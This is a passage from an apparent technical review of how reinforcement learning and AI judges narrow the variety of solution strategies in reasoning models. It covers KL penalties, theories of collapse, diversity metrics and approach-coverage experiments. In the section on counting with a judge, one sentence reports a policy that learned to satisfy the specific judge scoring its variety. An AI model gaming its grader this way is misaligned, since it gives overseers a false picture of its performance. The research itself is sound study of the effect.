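It grows only if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing average scores. When it is weak, the highest scores matter most, and the result can reverse. Suppose every conventional solution scores 0.9, while half of the unusual ones score 1 and half score 0.7, for an average of 0.85. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, the conventional approach gains. At 0.05, the unusual approach gains because training concentrates on the solutions that score 1. An unusual approach can thus survive harsh judging if the policy learns to present it in a way that scores well.

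Shapira and colleagues tested their condition on reward models, which score responses. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they compared scores for 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several new responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Similarly, comparing a judge's scores for correct solutions that use two different approaches could show which approach the judge would push a policy toward on each problem.

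Amplification doesn't occur if the judge is blind to method or gives every valid proof full marks, because $m_1$ and $m_0$ are then equal.

Pass-or-fail scoring removes small deductions, but the judge may still fail one approach more often, and the effect on the policy depends heavily on whether those failures are consistent or random. Suppose the judge fails 10% of correct conventional solutions and 20% of correct unusual ones. If it always fails the same write-ups, the policy can learn to avoid them, and with a weak penalty the odds of a conventional solution over an unusual one rise only from 3 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. If it fails solutions at random, the policy has no particular write-ups to avoid, so every unusual solution has an average reward 0.1 lower than a conventional one, and at a $\beta$ of 0.05 the odds reach 22 to 1.

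A strong KL penalty also limits narrowing, but it can prevent useful learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small Qwen model. On the PantryPlan task, a weight of 0.3 kept solutions about as diverse as they were at the start of training, and the chance of at least one correct solution in eight attempts was 83%. On MathIR, that chance was 21% with the same weight, compared with 82% for a method that replayed earlier correct solutions.

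The penalty is also poorly suited to protecting rare approaches. It averages over what the policy currently writes, so solutions the policy has stopped writing contribute nothing directly. Suppose a policy uses casework 80% of the time and the nine-cube argument 15% of the time, then replaces the nine-cube argument with casework. This adds only about 0.16 to the KL divergence. With a weight of 0.04, the penalty grows by 0.0065, while a judge that scores casework 0.1 higher adds 0.015 to the average reward, so the switch increases the net reward. *ARMOR* (2026) found the same weakness in training. As the weight increased, the divergence that the penalty measures fell sharply, but the divergence in the opposite direction, which grows when a policy drops things it used to write, fell much more slowly.

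### Narrowing without a biased judge

If all correct solutions get the same reward, they share the same factor $e^{R/\beta}$, so the best policy keeps their starting ratios for any $\beta$, as GX-Chen and colleagues show. Eliminating the errors from a policy with 80% casework, 15% nine-cube arguments and 5% errors would leave 84% casework and 16% nine-cube arguments. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes this error-free limit as the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out.

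Yet models trained with answer checks often lose variety. In all the theories, the reward doesn't protect rare approaches, but the theories differ on what makes those approaches disappear.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two biases. The first, selection bias, is that a rare correct solution is less likely to appear in the rollouts and so less likely to be rewarded. The second, reinforcement bias, is that common solutions gain more probability than rare ones. In the example above, casework gains 4.2 percentage points and the nine-cube argument gains 0.8. These gains are proportional to the starting shares, so reinforcement bias alone leaves the ratio between the two unchanged, and in this account the narrowing must come from rare solutions that the rollouts miss.

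Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, attribute the loss of diversity under GRPO to chance. Their theory, Distributional Creative Reasoning, treats the policy as a population of solutions whose shares change during training. On average, GRPO does not change the ratios between correct solutions. But each batch is a random sample, so the shares drift, as gene frequencies do in a small population, until one solution or a small group dominates. In simulations with eight correct and four wrong solutions, this took a median of about 4,700 steps with batches of 16. With batches of 64, it did not happen within 5,000 steps. The theory gives different results for other training methods. STaR, which trains a model on its own successful solutions, collapsed onto one solution almost immediately, while DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses,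 evened out the shares.

In other theories, common approaches have a systematic advantage. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, model a policy that adjusts one number for each possible outcome by ordinary gradient ascent. If outcomes $i$ and $j$ have probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ and advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

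Even when the advantages are equal and positive, the odds increasingly favor the more common outcome. Suppose a policy uses two correct approaches 40% and 20% of the time and is wrong the other 40%. Under this equation, the odds between the approaches grow from 2:1 to about 8:1 by the time errors fall to 1%. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model, the odds would stay at 2:1 on average, because each approach grows in proportion to its current share. Real networks match neither model exactly, because the same parameters produce every solution.

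Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call collapse inevitable, because their equation describes training on reward alone. Adding a KL penalty changes the optimum to one that keeps the starting ratios. The push toward collapse also fades as errors disappear, because the advantages shrink to zero when every solution is correct.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar feedback loop. In simulations with three correct outputs and no KL penalty, one output got ahead by chance and took over, even when the outputs started out equally likely. An approach becomes very hard to recover once its share is well below one over the number of rollouts in a group, because it seldom appears. At a share of 2%, like the rarest approach in the 78/20/2 example, it appears in only about 15% of groups of eight. A biased judge could therefore do lasting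 harm early in training, even if developers later replaced it with a fair one.

Dymetman suggests that limited model capacity could also cause collapse. A network may be unable to represent the filtered starting model exactly, so training can only approximate it. In a small example, one candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly the original mix of answers. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. When $\beta$ is below about 0.064, the training objective favors the narrower policy because it is 5 points more accurate.

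Researchers also disagree about how much the direction of the KL divergence matters. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues argue that the direction used in standard training encourages a policy to concentrate on a few likely solutions and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible model can preserve several kinds of solution with either direction, and that the rewards and the penalty's weight matter more. Both could be right if real models are only partly flexible.

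Huang and colleagues make the strongest claim, which is that GRPO and two related methods concentrate nearly all of a problem's probability on one strategy, and that accuracy eventually collapses too because a model needs several strategies to solve varied problems. Their proof requires particular relationships between the learning rate and the length of solutions, so it doesn't show that every training run must end this way.

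These theories make different predictions about which approach survives. Under purely random drift, an approach's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so the nine-cube argument would take over on about 16% of problems like the cube problem. Feedback would usually favor whichever approach was already ahead. A biased judge would push the policy toward the approach the judge prefers, even if the policy seldom used it. The triangle problem could distinguish the last two effects, because feedback would entrench the angle-bisector formula, while a judge that prefers textbook methods would favor Pythagoras' theorem.

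## Measuring the variety of strategies in reasoning traces

To find out whether training narrows a policy, researchers have to count the approaches in its solutions. Reading thousands of solutions by hand takes too long, so most studies use an automatic measure of variety. Many of these measures respond to wording, layout or accuracy, so they can rise while the number of approaches falls.

### Words and equations

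The simplest measures compare words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and $G(s)$ is the collection of n-grams in solution $s$. The n-gram distance between solutions $A$ and $B$ is

$$d(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|G(A) \cap G(B)|}{|G(A) \cup G(B)|},$$

which is 0 if they contain the same n-grams and 1 if they share none. Self-BLEU does something similar for a whole set of solutions. It takes BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how much a text overlaps with reference texts, applies it to each solution with all the others as references, and averages the results. A high value means little variety, so studies such as *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) report 1 minus Self-BLEU.

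Another option is to count distinct n-grams. Longer texts contain more of them by chance, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, correct for this. If a set of outputs has $T$ n-grams, $U$ of them distinct, and the model's vocabulary has $V$ tokens, their measure is

$$\frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}.$$

On a story-writing task, training raised this score from 0.23 to 0.80 because the wording became more varied, even though the stories themselves became more similar. The average distance between their embeddings, which reflect content, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

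*Progress or Regress?* (2024) introduced a measure specific to mathematics, which divides the number of distinct equations in a set of solutions by the total number of equations. The wording of a solution does not affect the score, but its layout does. For example, the long and short ways of applying the quadratic formula to $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ contain different equations, although the method is the same. The measure is also less useful for arguments made mostly in words, because they contain few equations to compare.

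### Embeddings and steps

Embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two solutions' embeddings. For a set of solutions, researchers usually average it over all pairs. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) show that this distance can be small even when two solutions use different strategies. In one example, the task is to find the constant term of a sum of two products of quadratics. One solution expands everything. The other multiplies only the constants, 1 by −2 in the first product and −1 by 3 in the second, and adds the results to get −5. The distance between the full texts was 0.015, close to the middle of the range for all the pairs that Ju and colleagues measured.

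The Vendi score, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), turns similarities into an effective number of different items. It starts with a table of the similarities between $N$ solutions, divides every entry by $N$ and finds the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to 1. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves that if solutions had a similarity of 1 when they used the same approach and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues would equal each approach's share of the solutions. Four equally common approaches would then score 4. Real embeddings don't separate approaches this way. The two constant-term solutions have eigenvalues of 0.9925 and 0.0075, so they score 1.05 instead of 2.

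Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based diversity measures. They separated variety (how many categories a collection contains), balance (how evenly items are spread over the categories) and disparity (how different the categories are). No measure responded to only one of these, so a lower score could mean that a policy dropped an approach, used it less often, or wrote up its approaches more similarly. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several others, including the Vendi score. The tests used sentences from Wikipedia, so the ranking may differ for long solutions.

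Ju and colleagues' own measure, reasoning path divergence, compares steps. A language model summarizes each solution as a short list of steps, and each summary gets an embedding. If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the steps of the shorter list and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ those of the longer one, the divergence is

$$D(A, B) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_{j} \left(1 - \cos(a_i, b_j)\right).$$

The measure matches each step of the shorter solution with the most similar step of the longer one and averages the distances between them. The constant-term solutions scored 0.259, higher than 87% of pairs.

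To test the measure, Ju and colleagues used it to pick the most different pair of solutions for each of 100 problems, then had an AI judge classify whether the two solutions used different methods. The judge classified 53% of these pairs as different, compared with 40% of pairs picked using full-text embeddings and 27% of pairs picked at random. Some of the pairs classified as different probably used the same method, because in a separate check against human labels, the judge misclassified 13 of 50 same-method pairs as different.

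Averaging over steps also hides differences between solutions that share most of their steps, such as solutions to the triangle problem that all start from the angle bisector theorem. If three of four steps match exactly and the fourth has a distance of 0.4, the divergence is only 0.1. A new idea that appears only in the longer solution may not count at all.

Entailment-based diversity uses a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. The similarity $s_{ij}$ of two outputs is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both directions, and the diversity of a set is 1 minus the average $s_{ij}$. A value near 0 means the outputs imply each other, and a value above 1 means they tend to contradict each other. Correct solutions to one problem shouldn't contradict each other even if they use different methods, so this measure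 is better at detecting disagreement about the answer than differences in method. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped a model from reasoning before it answered school arithmetic problems, its entailment-based diversity rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while its embedding diversity stayed the same. They attribute the rise to a greater variety of wrong answers.

Mistakes can inflate other measures too. On mathematics, Karouzos and colleagues found that 57% to 64% of the fall in embedding diversity after training remained when they compared only correct outputs. The rest came from the model making fewer errors. They also removed the reasoning traces before measuring diversity, so their results describe the variety of final answers and are weak evidence of how the models reached them.

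### Token entropy and pass@k

Token entropy measures how undecided a policy is about its next token. If $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$, the entropy at that point is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log_2 p(v),$$

and researchers average it over all the positions in a solution. The choice between two equally likely approaches adds one bit. So does an even choice between "so" and "therefore", a substitution that Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LaDi-RL*, use to show how a model can vary its text without changing its strategy. A solution with 20 such word choices has 20 bits of entropy and more than a million possible wordings, all of the same argument.

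Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. If a policy writes $n$ solutions to a problem and $c$ are correct, the usual estimate, given in *LUMOS* (2026), is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over problems. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* and *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) both describe it as reflecting a model's ability to generate diverse solutions. But the formula contains only the number of correct solutions. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that two models with the same success rate on a problem have the same pass@k for every $k$, however their correct solutions are divided among approaches. Suppose one policy solves the cube problem half the time, always by casework. Another also solves it half the time but splits its correct solutions evenly between casework and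 the nine-cube argument. Pass@4 is about 94% for both.

Guessing can raise pass@k as well. A policy that picks at random among four options has a pass@16 of 99%, which is why *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), as $k$ grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems the policy has any chance of getting right.

Pass@k is still worth checking because it measures one possible harm of narrowing. Kang and colleagues note that it often falls at large $k$ after reinforcement learning, which probably means the policy has become less able to solve some hard problems. Losing an approach could be the cause. Suppose a policy's usual approach always fails on a problem, and a rare one that it uses 2% of the time always works. Its pass@64 is 73%, and it drops to zero if the rare approach disappears. If the usual approach also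 works, as on the cube problem, losing the rare one may leave pass@k unchanged.

Token entropy and pass@k can rank models differently. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* cites an experiment in which a model trained on its own sampled demonstrations had higher token entropy but a lower pass@16 than one trained by reinforcement learning.

### Testing the measures against people

Lee and colleagues checked several of these measures against human judgments of whether two solutions use the same approach. For each of 20 competition-style problems, they chose four pairs of correct, model-written solutions, two that they thought shared an approach and two that they thought did not. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, labeled the 80 pairs, with two annotators for each pair. The two agreed on 80% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected from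 random guessing. Lee and colleagues settled the disagreements themselves.

Bigram distance and embedding distance often disagreed with these labels, and Lee and colleagues identified two confounds. The first is shared setup text. Solutions to the same problem tend to restate the same conditions, define the same quantities and format the answer the same way. In the median problem, the average word in a solution appeared in 61% of the correct solutions. Both measures distinguished approaches less well on problems with more of this overlap.

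The second is paraphrase. Lee and colleagues had solutions rewritten without changing the approach, for example by turning $y = mx + b$ into $mx - y + b = 0$. These small changes pushed two solutions with the same approach further apart than original solutions with different approaches. Changing the whole presentation as well made little further difference.

The two confounds can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example. Suppose every solution has 300 distinct bigrams. Two solutions use different approaches but share 180 bigrams of setup, so their distance is $1 - 180/420 = 0.57$. Two others use the same approach in different words and share only 100 bigrams, so their distance is $1 - 100/500 = 0.80$ and they look more varied than the first pair.

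Lee and colleagues then ran a larger test on problems that can be solved in at least three ways. An AI judge sorted solutions from three base models by approach, and the researchers drew pairs of solution sets in which one set covered exactly one more approach than the other. They tested five measures: n-gram distance, Self-BLEU, embedding distance, distinct equations and reasoning path divergence. Concordance is how often a measure gives the more varied set the higher score, and guessing would yield 50%. All five had high concordance when comparing sets with one and two approaches, but much lower concordance for two versus three or three versus four. The pattern also held with four other embedding models, with sets of six solutions, and on harder problems from OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad questions.

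The higher tiers are partly harder by design. Lee and colleagues spread each set of four solutions as evenly as they could over its approaches, which has this effect on the six pairs within a set:

| Comparison | Solutions per approach | Pairs with different approaches |
|---|---|---|
| One approach against two | 4 against 2, 2 | 0 against 4 |
| Two approaches against three | 2, 2 against 2, 1, 1 | 4 against 5 |
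| Three approaches against four | 2, 1, 1 against 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 against 6 |

Any noisy measure that averages over pairs would do worse when only one pair changes, even if it tracked approaches correctly on average. Lee and colleagues also compared single pairs, which avoids this problem, but the measures still performed poorly. Embedding distance did worst in these comparisons, and reasoning path divergence did no better than counting shared bigrams, even though it uses summaries and step matching. These measures therefore can't reliably show which of two policies uses more approaches when both use several.

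### Approach coverage

The alternative is to sort the solutions by approach and count the groups. Lee and colleagues do this with approach coverage, written cov@$N$, which is the expected number of distinct approaches among $N$ correct solutions to a problem. Suppose a policy has written $M$ correct solutions, and $n_i$ of them use approach $i$. A random draw of $N$ solutions misses approach $i$ only if all $N$ come from the other $M - n_i$. Adding up each approach's chance of appearing gives

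$$\text{cov@}N = \sum_i \left(1 - \frac{\binom{M-n_i}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}\right).$$

If 16 correct solutions split 12, 3 and 1 over three approaches, there are $\binom{16}{4} = 1{,}820$ ways to draw four of them. Only 1 draw misses the most common approach, 715 miss the one with three solutions, and 1,365 miss the one with a single solution. The approaches therefore have chances of 0.999, 0.607 and 0.250 of appearing, which add up to a cov@4 of 1.86. If the solutions split 6, 5 and 5 instead, the chances are 0.885, 0.819 and 0.819, and cov@4 is 2.52. Both policies use three approaches, but a small sample from the second shows more of them on average.

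Other statistics can be computed from the same groups. *FlowBalance* (2026) reports Simpson diversity, commonly defined as the chance that two items drawn at random with replacement fall in different groups. The table compares these statistics with pass@k and with the Vendi score that would result if embeddings separated approaches perfectly.

| Measure | All 16 by one approach | 12, 3, 1 | 6, 5, 5 |
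|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approaches | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| cov@4 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 2.52 |
| Simpson diversity | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Vendi score (ideal case) | 1.00 | 2.02 | 2.99 |
| pass@4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Coverage depends on the number of draws. Lee and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem and used $N = 16$, which gives rare approaches more chance to appear. With 64 correct solutions in the same proportions as the examples, cov@16 would be 2.67 for the uneven mix and 3.00 for the even one, a much smaller gap than with four draws. A study that uses a large $N$ could therefore miss a policy's growing reliance on one approach, as long as the others still turn up occasionally.

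The choice of problems also matters. Lee and colleagues kept a problem only if a small model could carry out at least three different approaches to it. About a third of the training problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, passed this filter, but only 9 of 1,319 GSM8K school word problems did. When solutions to GSM8K problems vary, they therefore probably don't differ in approach. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports a sampling method that raised embedding diversity on GSM8K without raising pass@10.

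To compare policies fairly, Lee and colleagues also limited their coverage figures to 150 problems on which every version of their smaller model gave at least 16 correct solutions. The policy already solves these problems fairly often, so the figures don't measure the range of approaches it tries on problems it cannot solve.

### Relying on a judge to count

Sorting solutions at this scale requires an AI judge, so the evidence about biased judges comes from another judge. Counting is easier than grading, since the judge only has to determine whether two solutions rest on the same idea. But a judge that doesn't recognize an unusual idea might classify it as a familiar one. In the 12, 3, 1 example, if the judge merged the single unusual solution with the 12 conventional ones, it would report a split of 13 and 3, and a cov@4 of 1.61. If training then replaced the unusual approach with the conventional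 one, true coverage would fall from 1.86 to 1.61, but the judge's figure would stay the same, and researchers would miss the loss they are looking for.

Lee and colleagues' rule of merging when in doubt tends to lower the number of distinct approaches counted. They adopted it because in early trials the judge had separated solutions over differences in notation and verification steps. The judge also works in two passes, first grouping up to eight solutions at a time and then grouping one representative from each group. The second pass can join groups but cannot separate two approaches that the first pass merged.

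The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with the final human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, including 62 of the 64 on which both annotators had agreed. These figures imply that it matched Lee and colleagues' ruling on only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, so it is reliable on clear cases but of little use on borderline ones. The labels cover only solutions that models wrote, which may include few truly unusual ideas.

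As another check, Lee and colleagues repeated the work with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5. It also agreed with 85% of the labels, though it made more mistakes than GPT-5.2 on the clear pairs and fewer on the disputed ones. Both judges found less coverage in every trained model than in the untrained one. But of the four training methods, the one that preserved the most coverage under GPT-5.2 preserved the least under Claude, and the gap between best and worst shrank from 0.37 approaches to 0.08. Large differences in coverage therefore seem trustworthy, while a difference of a few tenths may depend on the judge. The judge used for measurement also has to be kept out of training, since Lee and colleagues found that a policy rewarded for variety learned to satisfy the particular judge counting its approaches.

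Judges can agree and still be wrong, because they may make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by first having people sort published solutions to 80 competition problems into 217 strategies. In a check on 30 of the problems, two people working separately agreed 93% of the time. Two AI models then matched new solutions to these strategies, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. When people reviewed 261 solutions on which both models had agreed, they accepted the choice of strategy 85% of the time.

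A list of strategies also determines which solutions count as different, and researchers draw that line in different places. One GPT-5.4 solution to the cube problem starts with all $3^8 = 6{,}561$ towers of eight in three colors and subtracts those that use too many cubes of one color. Yang and colleagues classify this as a form of casework. In their instructions to their judge, Ju and colleagues give casework and complementary counting (subtracting the unwanted cases from the total) as an example of two different methods.

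A human list of strategies is also incomplete. The four models that Yang and colleagues tested found 50 valid strategies missing from the human list. The researchers had asked for several distinct strategies at once, so this result shows what the models can produce on request. Coverage measures what a policy writes when nobody asks for variety, and training could reduce coverage without reducing the model's ability to produce varied strategies when asked.

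## What training does to the range of strategies

Training without a judge sets the baseline, because a policy can lose approaches even when the reward depends only on the final answer.

### Training on correct answers

Lee and colleagues trained two small Qwen models with GRPO on problems from MATH, with eight rollouts per problem and a reward for correct answers. They then measured approach coverage, the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem. Accuracy in the table is the share of OlympiadBench problems a model solves on its first attempt.

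| Model | Training steps | Accuracy | Approaches among 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0 | 15.2% | 2.30 |
| 3 billion parameters | 100 | 27.8% | 1.79 |
| 3 billion parameters | 200 | 31.4% | 1.45 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0 | 19.1% | 1.96 |
| 7 billion parameters | 100 | 37.1% | 1.76 |

Coverage cannot fall below 1, so training can remove only the approaches beyond the first. For the smaller model, the number of these additional approaches fell 40% in 100 steps, from 1.30 to 0.79, and reached 0.45 after 200 steps. For the larger model, it fell by 0.20, or 20%. Lee and colleagues repeated the 100-step run on the smaller model with three random seeds. Coverage averaged 1.71 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the smaller model's loss is far larger than chance variation between runs. The larger model's loss is only about twice that standard deviation and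 comes from a single run.

The count includes only correct solutions, so a drop in wrong answers cannot directly explain the fall. Checking answers can still favor one approach if the policy makes fewer mistakes with it. Suppose a policy tries two approaches equally often and is right 80% of the time with the first and 40% with the second. The first gets twice the average reward, and if the policy learns to prefer it, the correct solutions will become more uniform. Lee and colleagues did not separate this effect from chance drift or from common approaches tending to become more common.

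Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to how much models train on problems they can already solve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes through the MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of the eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

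Their argument starts from how quickly pass@256 reaches its ceiling. If a policy solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably somewhere near 1/8. At exactly that rate, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-15}.$$

Further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can still shift probability toward the solutions the policy already favors. One success in eight attempts is weak evidence about the true success rate, so Chen and colleagues average over all the rates that could have produced it. On that average, a slight increase in the success rate is expected to improve pass@256 only about 3% as much as it would for a problem with no successes.

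They also tested the argument experimentally. When they updated the policy only on problems with no correct rollouts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on two hard benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. After ordinary training, the model solved some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that it had previously solved.

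Chen and colleagues did not count approaches. A fall in pass@256 shows that the policy now fails on some problems it used to solve occasionally, and losing an approach is one possible reason. Their account still matters for judges because, when every rollout is correct, a judge that scores them differently causes updates that an answer check would not. Chen and colleagues think further training does the most harm on these problems.

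Diversity can also fall very early in training. In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two models that take images as well as text, and measured the embedding distance between ten responses to each example. The distance dropped sharply within the first 20 steps. They conclude that the models settle on a few strategies before they have learned much. On one geometry problem, a trained model kept solving equations, while its untrained version found a simpler route by checking candidates. On a counting task, the trained model listed objects one by one, while the untrained model used elimination.

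Tian and colleagues chose these examples from cases where the trained model failed, so the examples do not show how often it loses a useful strategy. The early drop might also come from layout, since a model may learn in its first few training steps to lay out its answers uniformly, and layout affects embeddings. Sorting the responses by approach would have distinguished a loss of strategies from a change in layout, but Tian and colleagues measured only the distance between embeddings.

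### Imitation and preference data

Most models go through other kinds of training before reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example responses. Preference training with DPO then trains it on pairs of better and worse responses. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity after each stage for Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released intermediate versions. The table shows changes in the average embedding distance between outputs, as a percentage of the untuned model's distance, averaged over 15 tasks.

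| Version | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity during imitation, when it learned from 2.3 million reasoning traces by two other models. The Instruct version started from the narrowed Think model and then imitated examples from a wider range of sources, which recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training data largely determines when the loss occurs, although both versions end up at about the same level of diversity.

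Karouzos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone left 93% of the diversity in Olmo, while Lee and colleagues found that it removed 40% of the smaller Qwen model's additional approaches. The two groups measured different things, so these results may not conflict. Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance, which can stay high while approaches disappear if the model writes up the remaining ones in more varied ways. Their average also includes story writing and summarization, which a reward for correct mathematics or code may affect very little.

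Measured diversity can also fall without a loss of strategies. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, reinforcement learning lowered the Instruct version's diversity by 37% of the untuned model's level. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct strategy. But Lee and colleagues found hardly any GSM8K problems with three or more approaches, so most of the lost diversity was probably in wording, layout or wrong answers.

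Comparing models at equal accuracy gives better evidence that imitation narrows them. On algebra problems, a Think model made to answer without reasoning first and a model trained only by reinforcement learning on mathematics both got about 49% right, but the second model's correct answers were twice as diverse. However, the Think model was not trained to answer without reasoning, and making it do so could have affected its diversity as well as its accuracy.

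Board games allow a cleaner test, because a computer can list every best move. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on tic-tac-toe and three variants of it, without reinforcement learning or a judge. One set of training examples showed only the first best move on the computer's list for each position, while another showed all the best moves. Both sets had the same positions and number of examples.

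To find out how much narrowing better play requires, they calculated the highest entropy that a player of a given accuracy can have. If $k$ of the $n$ legal moves are best and the player picks a best move with probability $p$, the limit is

$$H_{\max} = h(p) + p \log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k),$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The player reaches this limit by spreading its choices evenly over the best moves and evenly over the others. In a position with six legal moves, three of them best, a random player has an entropy of 2.58 bits. A player who is right 90% of the time can have up to 2.05 bits, and a perfect player 1.58. Perfect play therefore costs one bit, and any further loss is unnecessary.

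Training reduced the variety of the models' moves much more than it had to. After training on single moves with written reasoning, the model chose nearly the same move every time it saw a position. Variety fell faster than accuracy rose, and much of the loss came in the first few passes through the data. Training on all the best moves preserved more variety, and with written reasoning it was about as accurate as training on single moves when tested on positions from the training set.

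Across trained and untrained models, asking for written reasoning before the move lowered entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, but accuracy improved substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Sha and colleagues suggest that a model starts with a slight preference for one move and that its reasoning strengthens that preference.

The experiment used small games played mainly by one model, and choosing a move in tic-tac-toe is different from choosing an approach to a proof. But it shows that a model can learn a convention without any judge. The solver's first move was no better than the alternatives, and the model learned to play it because the examples contained no other first move. Similarly, training on solutions that always use casework could teach a model to use casework on the cube problem.

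In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model according to a learned prediction of what people prefer. According to a summary by Karouzos and colleagues, RLHF made responses more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. The finding concerns the variety of text in tasks such as summarization, so it is only weak evidence about the variety of approaches to a mathematical problem.

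Newer work has replaced it as the best evidence on reasoning models in two respects. Lee and colleagues count approaches directly, and the Olmo versions show how much diversity a model has lost before preference training starts. Developers have also changed the rewards, which for reasoning models now come largely from answer checks and AI graders.

The Olmo preference data hint that AI judges may reduce diversity. Preference training removed 23 points of diversity from the Instruct version, whose data included some pairs judged by a GPT model, and 4 points from the Think version, whose data included none. Part of the difference arises because Think had less diversity left to lose, but Think also lost a smaller share of what remained, about a tenth compared with more than a third for Instruct. The judged pairs could be responsible, but Instruct's data also included multi-turn conversations,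 and Karouzos and colleagues think the models' different starting points matter more than the difference in preference data.

### Training on a judge's scores

A judge may be least reliable when it has to choose between equally good answers, which is also when its preferences have the most influence. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of responses to open-ended requests, with 25 people assessing each item. They compared these with assessments by language models, AI judges and reward models (models trained to predict preferences). All three matched people less well when the responses were of similar overall quality but individuals disagreed about them.

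Suppose 13 of the 25 people prefer one response and 12 prefer the other. A judge that has learned to predict the majority will choose the majority's response every time, so a 52% preference among people becomes a 100% preference in the reward. Training on that reward would discard a response that nearly half of the people preferred. Training could likewise discard one of two valid proofs if experts differ in taste and the judge always chooses the proof that more of them prefer.

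Jiang and colleagues' result does not show that judges choose the more conventional response. Judges are likely to agree somewhat less with human ratings when responses are similar in quality, because the ratings are close together and the same amount of random error will put them in the wrong order more often. The responses came from finished models, and the researchers did not train a policy on the judges' scores.

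The better-known finding in *Artificial Hivemind* is that a model often gives similar responses to the same request. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity between one model's responses was above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that responses to the same request look similar even when their ideas differ. In their own test, between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8. Pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is probably real. The critique does not examine the result about judges. Neither study compared models before and after a particular kind of training, so the repetition cannot be traced to judges.

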